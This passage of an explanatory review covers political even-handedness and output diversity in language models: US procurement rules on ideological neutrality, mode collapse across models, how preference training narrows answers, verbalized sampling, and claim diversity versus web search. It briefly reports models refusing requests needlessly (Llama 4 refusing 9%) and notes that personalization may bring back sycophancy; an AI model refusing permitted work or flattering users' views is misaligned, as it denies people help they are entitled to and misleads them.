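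Newer Claude models scored 99% for even-handedness in Anthropic's 2026 results, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run site tried its own 36 pairs of mirror prompts on two of the models, and an outside model judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. The result is consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, since a model that is even-handed 92% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 36.

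### US rules on ideological neutrality

US government purchasing rules now address political slant in AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

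The neutrality rule forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, which may not cover a political lean that a model picks up by accident from web text or raters. The rule also allows such judgments if a user's prompt asks for them or if users can readily see them. A developer could therefore comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. By March 11, 2026, agencies had to require compliance in new contracts and give employees a way to report violations. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025). Hickok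 (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, made a new AI contract clause mandatory. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must provide test documentation on request. The government may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what the phrase means and that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they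 dislike.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month, with sample contract language that its branches can adapt to each purchase. Whether any of these rules changes how models answer will depend on which tests agencies accept. As the table above shows, the choice of test can nearly reverse the ranking of models.

### Can a single answer be neutral?

Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, but OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against it in his test. Arguing for it would match the majority view but would also take a side. A compromise, such as keeping the penalty only for mass murder, is also a position, and opponents of all executions would reject it. Many scholars hold that no answer is politically neutral, and that middle positions tend to benefit the stronger side.

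A model could instead answer in proportion to public opinion, for example by supporting the death penalty as often as Americans do. It would score perfectly on Santurkar and colleagues' measure, but each user would get only one side, chosen at random.

A model that refuses to answer avoids endorsing a side, but it doesn't help the user, and it is biased if it refuses one side's requests more often. Developers treat needless refusals as a fault. Llama 4 refused 9% of the requests in Anthropic's test, the most of any model tested. The user loses less help when the model declines only to choose, for example by explaining where the candidates stand without recommending one.

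Presenting several views is closest to what users in the Stanford and Dartmouth study preferred, but someone still has to decide which views to include and how much space each gets. Two sides may be enough for a dispute between two parties, but they can't represent the differences among the 60 groups in Santurkar and colleagues' study. Some positions may not deserve equal treatment. In Schaul's test, for example, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. *IssueBench* likewise accepts that a model should take a consistent stance on some issues.

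OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for a default that is as neutral as possible and that users can personalize, because people disagree about what "neutral" means. Personalization gives users control, but it may also bring back sycophancy. A conservative and a progressive who set their own preferences could get opposite answers to the same question, and neither would see the other's answer.

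## Open-ended requests: why different models give similar answers

People also ask chatbots for stories, slogans and gift ideas. Unlike survey questions, which offer a few fixed answers, these requests could have thousands of good ones. No survey shows how often each answer should appear, so choosing a baseline is even harder than for political opinions. In mode collapse, a model keeps returning a few typical answers. Users could get more variety by switching to another model, but only if its answers are different.

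### Real requests and repeated answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public record of conversations with chatbots. More than half asked for creative content, and 15% asked for ideas. The researchers tested over 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 of the requests, 50 times each.

The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, like those in the résumé-matching tests. Two texts whose lists of numbers point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

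Some answers matched word for word. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from different companies also overlapped, which is more surprising. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of iPhone cases.

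Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. By this measure, the models were closer to distinct than to interchangeable.

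### How similar are two different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that unrelated requests are too easy a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

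The researchers found such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data, once by having a language model label each answer's main idea and once by grouping the embeddings. The median similarity was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the groups, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' test with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8. High similarity was therefore still two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas, but the difference is far smaller than the original comparison suggested.

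Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the answers of 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The weaver group was therefore much smaller than it looked, and the answers were more concentrated on one idea. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

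People might often compare time to a river too, since the comparison is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to on a small scale, but suspected that most of the crowd workers had submitted AI-written text.

### Models and people on creativity tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. The alternative uses test involves listing creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. Forward flow involves starting from one word and writing a chain of up to 20 words, each following from the one before. The divergent association task involves naming ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

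The main comparison used seven models from seven different developers. Originality measures how far an answer's meaning is from the prompt or from the other words in the same answer. Variety is the average distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means the answers are the same.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
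| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, and slightly more so on two of the tests, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. These results are compatible. If every model suggested playing a fork as a musical instrument, each answer would be far from a fork's usual purpose, but all the answers would be identical.

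Models may also phrase their answers alike, which would raise the measured similarity. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap in variety roughly halved, with models scoring 0.708 and people 0.850. The form of the answers therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Any crowd workers who secretly used AI would have made the human answers more alike, so the researchers also checked older data from in-person tests. Those answers were more varied than the crowd workers' on the alternative uses test, but less varied on the other two.

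Using models from different developers added little variety. Five of Meta's Llama models had a variety of 0.441 on a longer version of the alternative uses test, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Where shared answers come from

Different developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data such as Common Crawl, the shared goal of predicting the next token, and similar methods of later training. If "time is a river" is the most common metaphor in the shared text, every model that learns the text well will give it the highest probability.

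Synthetic data, or text written by models, can add to the overlap. If two developers train on answers from the same older model, both new models may pick up the phrases it uses most. Jiang and colleagues suggest this and shared data pipelines as possible explanations for the similarity between different companies' models. They couldn't test either one because the companies don't publish the details of their training.

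Shared data can explain why different models favor the same answer, but not why they give it so often. A model that matched its data would still produce the less common metaphors as often as they appear in the data. Sampling settings remove some of them. In their main test, Jiang and colleagues set top-p, a common sampling setting, to 0.9. At each step, this keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a rare opening word may never appear. Variety also shrinks earlier, during training.

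### How a taste for the familiar narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to the people whose ratings guide preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have even a slight preference for such text, training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers.

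Let p₀ be an answer's probability before preference training. Zhang and colleagues use it as a measure of familiarity, since a model trained on a huge body of text gives typical answers a high probability. They assume that raters' scores follow

score = quality + α × log(p₀)

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Preference training looks for the model whose answers score highest on average, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The developer sets the weight of the penalty, β. The best solution makes each answer's new probability, p, proportional to p₀ × exp(score ÷ β). Substituting the formula for the score gives

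p ∝ p₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If α is zero, p₀ keeps a power of 1, and only quality changes the probabilities. If α is positive, the power is above 1. When several answers are then equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out, which leaves the same effect as sampling at a temperature below 1, except that it is built into the model.

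Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and rescaling gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

| Answer | Before | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| Least familiar | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

The same arithmetic shows when different models become more alike. If two models both start with the 60/30/10 split, they give the same answer 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). With power 2, this rises to 65%. If the second model instead starts with a 30/60/10 split over the same answers, so that its most likely answer is different, the two models agree 37% of the time before training and 31% after. Training that favors familiar answers therefore makes each model more repetitive, but it makes the models more alike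 only if they already have the same most likely answer.

### How well the explanation holds up

To test whether raters prefer familiar text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then used two models that had only been pretrained to measure how familiar each answer was. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

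In their statistical model, an α of 0.57 means that raters find one answer more helpful than another about 64% of the time if its tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable, and about 53% of the time if they are only 1.2 times as probable. The estimates of α can't be put directly into the formula for p, because the researchers averaged familiarity over an answer's tokens, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

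Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Familiar wording may be clearer, and clearer answers are more helpful, so α may partly reflect a legitimate preference for clarity. Equal quality is a more plausible assumption for open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality. Training can therefore favor one answer even when people as a group see no clear difference.

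Fine-tuning on example conversations, which comes before preference training, also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, continue poems, and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity. Diversity was 45.4% after pretraining, 20.8% after fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training. Most of the loss came before preference training, so raters' preferences between answers can't directly account for that part.

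Which training stage reduces variety more depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of another open model, Olmo 3, that went through the same stages with different data. The versions trained on long written reasoning lost more variety in fine-tuning, while the ordinary chat versions lost more in preference training. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the chat markers separating a user's text from the model's also narrow the range of outputs, even at high temperature.

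A loss of variety isn't inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' answers are more varied than the data they should match, and fine-tuning can increase variety when there is too little or reduce it when there is too much.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers think this works because a model asked for one joke typically gives the most typical joke, whereas a request for a range of jokes typically produces a varied list. The user can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones with probabilities below some limit, such as 10%.

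In one example, researchers asked a model for stories that begin "Without a goodbye". When they asked for one story at a time, the model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her partner, Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one about a friend's farewell email, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method increased diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

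| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but hardly helped for stories, where the gain came mainly from also asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct answers within 100 answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

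The method takes more time and computing than asking for a single answer, and a user who wants only one answer has to choose among five. Quality also fell somewhat with the basic version, especially in smaller models. In larger models, more complex versions avoided the drop, such as one that asks the model to reason first. However, another language model judged the quality, and such judges agree poorly with professional writers, according to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).

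### Other remedies and their costs

Asking for creativity has a smaller effect. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the best score, variety on the alternative uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised variety, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from any unusual instruction.

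Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the share of answers that couldn't be sorted rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. The researchers did not test whether the answers were still good. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still gave similar ideas, which leaned strongly toward digital technology.

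In the example with three answers, raising the temperature to 2 would exactly undo a power of 2 and restore the 60/30/10 split. But software applies temperature to every token, so a higher temperature also makes misspellings and non sequiturs more likely. Research summarized in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* links higher temperature only weakly to novelty and more strongly to incoherence. Jiang and colleagues' test with the variety-increasing method already used a temperature of 2, along with a rule that removed very unlikely tokens. That rule keeps text readable but also limits how far the temperature can widen the range of answers.

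Developers can instead reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes DARLING, a method that rewards quality and diversity together. Its developers report that it preserved variety where earlier methods often lost it, on tasks with and without checkable answers. Related methods in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) give extra weight to good but rare answers, or reward novelty and surprise.

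Rewarding a model for giving different answers can lower their quality. Suppose a model writes nine river metaphors and one thief metaphor, and the reward for each is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that use a different idea. If all ten are equally good, the thief metaphor gets nine times the reward of each river metaphor. If it were only half as good, it would still get 4.5 times as much. A developer therefore has to limit how much difference can make up for poor quality, and has to define "different" carefully so that the model isn't rewarded for mere rewording.

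### Are newer models more varied?

Tests from 2026 gave mixed results on whether different models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between answers from different developers' models of about the same age. On the alternative uses test, this distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, so the study did not measure repetition within a model.

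Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of similarity instead of one, including measures of wording, sentence structure, formatting and length. They compared 15 open models from five families, one from each family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed, but different models became less similar to each other on 14 of 21.

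The two studies have similar results where they use the same kind of measure. Qiu and colleagues also found that the distance between whole-answer embeddings fell by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Newer models' answers seem to be more similar in gist but less similar in detail. They are also more alike in their use of lists but differ more in how they end.

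Sentence matching is probably closer than whole-answer embeddings to what readers notice. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, it correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.42 for the embeddings. However, Qiu and colleagues chose fairly small models because they needed at least 30 answers per prompt from each, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

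Individual models show little sign of becoming less repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 15 models, several of them from 2026, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same request, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues found. Qiu and colleagues found that repetition was growing.

### When sameness matters

Everyone who asks for 17 × 24 should get 408, since any other answer is wrong. For a story or a slogan, a typical answer may suit one user well. Similar answers become a problem when many people make the same request, because a slogan doesn't make a shop stand out if a thousand other shops use it too. A user who sees only one answer can't tell that others got much the same one.

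Similar answers can also mislead people who ask for advice or about disputed questions. Three friends asked whether someone should leave a job give partly independent judgments, but three models that learned from similar data may agree only because their training favors the same answer. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang and colleagues give a similar warning to developers who combine several models to get more diverse outputs.

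Variety can be useful even in mathematics, as long as the final answer doesn't vary. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition problems and trained smaller models on them. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the smaller models' average accuracy on math tests from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training on problems written with verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1–37.5%, depending on the version. *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (刘, 2026), describes work by researchers at Meta and MIT who have a model identify the type of task before it chooses how to vary its output. For an algebra problem, the model offers several ways to solve it.

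## Factual claims: chatbots compared with web search

Factual questions can also have many good answers. An essay on the French Revolution could include thousands of true statements, but a chatbot has to leave most of them out. Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured it in 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025.

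The 155 topics included 30 general ones, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and 125 people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War for Argentina. For each topic, every model received 200 differently worded requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, taken from *IssueBench*, the collection of real writing requests described earlier. Each model answered each request once from memory and once with retrieval, producing about 1.7 million responses in total. For retrieval, software found relevant passages in the top 20 Google results and added them to the prompt. The baseline was the text of the top 40 Google results for the topic's name.

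### From answers to a number

A language model split the responses into 70 million single claims. Software then grouped the claims that mean the same thing. Two claims count as the same if they entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the second does not entail the first, so these count as two claims. Comparing embeddings, as in the studies of creative answers, would be less exact. For example, the embeddings of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94.

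The measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a sample. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i, then

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The part in brackets is the entropy. Its exponential is the diversity, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same entropy. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the entropy is about 0.94 and the diversity about 2.6.

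Taking the same number of claims from each model would understate the differences in their diversity. Suppose one model makes 50 different claims about a topic, all equally common, and another makes 5,000. A sample of 500 claims would include practically all of the first model's claims but at most a tenth of the second's, so the second would look about 10 times as diverse instead of 100 times.

Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, which is the probability that the model's next claim would already be in the sample. It is roughly 1 minus the share of claims that appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, coverage is about 80%. The researchers then randomly removed claims from the samples with higher coverage until all the models' samples matched the lowest coverage among them. The Google samples mostly had even lower coverage, so the comparison understates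 Google's diversity.

### More varied than before, but less than Google

Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's answers were more than five times as diverse as those of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. These increases contradict the view that the variety in models' answers is staying low or shrinking. But every system's answers were still less diverse than the Google baseline.

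| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse system | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

Google's figure is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's, so GPT-5's is about 16% lower than Google's. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied.

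Scores on this measure rise with the detail of the answers as well as their variety. A model that gives the same 60 claims every time scores 60, while one that alternates between two completely different answers of 20 claims each scores only 40. Some of the rise over time may therefore come from models giving more detailed answers. When Wright and colleagues compared whole answers using embeddings instead, most of the rise disappeared. GPT-5 was an exception, with an average similarity 0.2 lower than GPT-4o's, so more detail probably isn't the only reason for its high score.

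The grouping software may also have favored Google. In an automatic check, about 14% of the leftover claims examined belonged in an existing group. If the wording of a fact varies more across web pages than across chatbot answers, the software would miss more matches among the web pages and exaggerate their diversity.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers didn't check whether the claims were true, so an invented date adds as much to the score as a real one. Because web pages contain errors too, it is unclear whether this favors chatbots or web search.

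### Retrieval, model size and country

Retrieval raised the diversity of the typical model's claims by about 70%, with larger gains for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about the other countries. Retrieval helped more when the Google results for a country's topics were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, so they may have missed pages that people elsewhere would have found.

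Larger models produced less diverse claims. Compared with medium models, small models had about 219 more effective claims per topic, and large models had about 186 fewer. The researchers suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. Small models also tend to make more mistakes, which would raise their diversity scores.

The researchers compared claims the models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries, to find out whose knowledge the models reflect. In five countries, the claims that matched the English articles were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local ones, and the reverse was not true in any country. For example, a model's account of an event in Brazil might include more of what is in the English article than of what is in the Portuguese one.

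All the requests were in English, so the result may not hold for someone who asks in Portuguese. Claims are also harder to match across languages than within English, and a longer English article offers more claims to match, both of which could enlarge the gap.

The sources shown in AI search also depend on the language of the question. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the sources that Google's AI summaries displayed for Chinese and English queries and found an overlap of about 3%. Some difference is expected because readers need sources they can understand, but two people who ask about the same event in Chinese and English may get accounts based on almost entirely different websites.

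### Valid answers that models leave out

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions, repeating each of 36 prompts 100 times. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a well-known physicist. Together, the ten models named only 70 of the 1,077 physicists on a Wikipedia list. Counting only valid answers keeps errors from being mistaken for diversity.

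The models' answers included between 2% (composers) and 24% (women philosophers) of the people listed for each profession. That difference mostly reflects the length of the lists, since the answers included more composers (121) than women philosophers (77). Low coverage is also less concerning because the prompts were for well-known people, and most of the 4,983 listed composers are not well known.

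The stronger evidence is that the models could easily have given more answers. In ten separate tries, they produced an average of 2.9 different valid names. When the user kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?" in one conversation, the average rose to 8.2 across ten answers. Raising the temperature made little difference, because it changed the wording of the articles more than the people they were about.

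The same pattern appeared in mathematical proofs. Models gave only Euclid's proof when asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. One correct proof is enough for someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true, but a student could learn different techniques from the others.

This study also shows how errors can look like variety. When the researchers kept asking for people not yet on a growing list, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a model with only 3 billion parameters, were invalid. It once listed Aristotle as a woman philosopher. But errors may not fully explain why small models scored higher in Wright and colleagues' study. With ordinary prompts in this study, Qwen 2.5 gave 4.0 valid names in ten tries, the most of any model, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Flash gave 1.9, the fewest.

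Newer models did not do better on this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 3.5 names, nearly twice as many as its successor. GPT-4o gave 2.5 and GPT-5.2 gave 2.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A model's essays can therefore contain a wider range of claims and still be about the same few people.

### The argument for knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that reliance on AI could gradually narrow what a society knows. In his definition of knowledge collapse, the information available to people shrinks over time, and people come to see the neglected information as less accessible or less useful.

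He tested the idea in a simulation with 25 people, in which a bell-shaped curve stands for everything there is to know. In each round, people can learn from the whole curve or from AI, which is cheaper but covers only the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the 100 most recent things people learned. People earn more the closer they bring this estimate to the true curve, and earlier rounds show them which source pays better. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the estimate to be the full range of what can be known.

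The distance between public knowledge and the truth runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. Peterson describes public knowledge as 2.3 times further from the truth when AI was 20% cheaper than when it had no price advantage.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the default version, AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. If it leaves out only the roughly 5% beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, public knowledge loses its extremes but doesn't keep getting narrower. Collapse is also milder if people quickly notice that neglected knowledge has become valuable.

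Wright and colleagues found that models leave out claims that a web search would turn up, which supports one part of the argument, but that newer models mostly leave out fewer, which counts against another. The study measured only what models offer, not whether people stop using other sources or come to place less value on information they don't see, and Peterson's definition requires both kinds of narrowing.

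*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a different cause of the same outcome. In this economic model, people who solve problems themselves also add to shared general knowledge. AI advice replaces some of that effort, so less general knowledge accumulates. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a model of this kind because its main result depends on how much AI changes people's effort, and nobody has measured that for the model. The paper also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge itself.

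### What people actually read

The Google baseline represents what many people could find collectively, not what one person reads. The pages averaged about 12,800 tokens, so all 40 results for a topic total over 500,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Users rarely look beyond the first ten results and often stop by the third.

A comparison closer to ordinary use found a much smaller gap. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's first ten results, as they appear on the results page, with answers from five AI search products. For each query, they listed the main concepts that appeared in any of the results or answers. Google's results covered 78% of these concepts on average, and the AI products covered 71% to 78%.

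Web search still did better on ambiguous or disputed questions. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of them vague or incomplete, Google's results typically covered 67% of the concepts and its AI summaries 55%. For yes-or-no questions, all ten Google results supported the same answer only 16% of the time, so users usually saw some disagreement. The AI products gave a single answer, which could change when the question was repeated. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI summary gave the answer "no", then "yes" five minutes later. Across many users, such changes would look like variety, even though at least one user would have been misinformed.

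The choice between chatbots and search is also becoming less clear, because search engines increasingly answer questions themselves. Time (2026) reported in May that Google would rebuild its search bar around AI, a change the company called its biggest in over 25 years. Google's chatbot-like AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). That figure doesn't include the AI summaries above ordinary results. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, found such summaries for 58% of 11,000 real queries. They also cite a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, and on the summary's own sources in only 1% of visits.

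AI search can also change whose knowledge people see. In the same tests, social media and forums made up 13.4% of the sources in Google's standard results and 8.5% of those in its AI summaries, but only 0.1% of those cited by GPT-4o mini with web search. That model relied more on encyclopedias and news sites. These sources are often more accurate, but they contain less of what ordinary people write about their own experience.

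Retrieval adds variety only if the retrieved documents are varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that retrieves text it wrote, and finds that its answers converge toward its earlier ones. Removing AI-written pages from the search results would not fully prevent this. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them without further help. An AI detector should not flag the article, since a person wrote it, but a chatbot that retrieved it would still be drawing on a list that came from a chatbot.

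## Writing with AI: the effect on ideas, style and culture

People who write with a chatbot can change or ignore its suggestions, so their finished texts may not be as similar as models' own answers. Randomized experiments can test whether help from AI makes people's writing more similar, because chance decides who gets that help. Studies of published writing cover far more text and a longer period, but they can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

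### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

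Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story seemed. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. All writers had first taken the divergent association task, a test of naming ten unrelated words. Writers who scored low on this test gained the most from AI, while the story ratings of high scorers hardly changed.

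Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages are only a rough guide, since the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

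Stories can each seem more novel yet be more alike as a group. Suppose four people write sea stories without AI, about a storm, a stowaway, a mutiny and a whale, and readers rate each story 4 out of 9 for novelty. With AI, three write about a treasure map and one about a ghost ship, and each story gets a 5. The average rating rises, but the number of plots falls from four to two. A reader who sees only one treasure story has no reason to rate it lower. In the experiment, each reader saw just six stories, two on each topic, and would seldom have noticed a repeated plot.

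Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, but if everyone uses it, readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from.

The AI ideas seem to have caused at least some of the similarity. Stories by people with access to AI were about 5% closer to the idea their writers had received than stories written without AI were to a random idea on the same topic. But some of the lost variety may not have been valuable. A story can differ from the others because it is muddled, and help that makes it coherent also moves it closer to the average. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also didn't let writers choose their own prompts or discuss an idea with the model, which might have led to more varied stories.

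### Autocomplete in India and the United States

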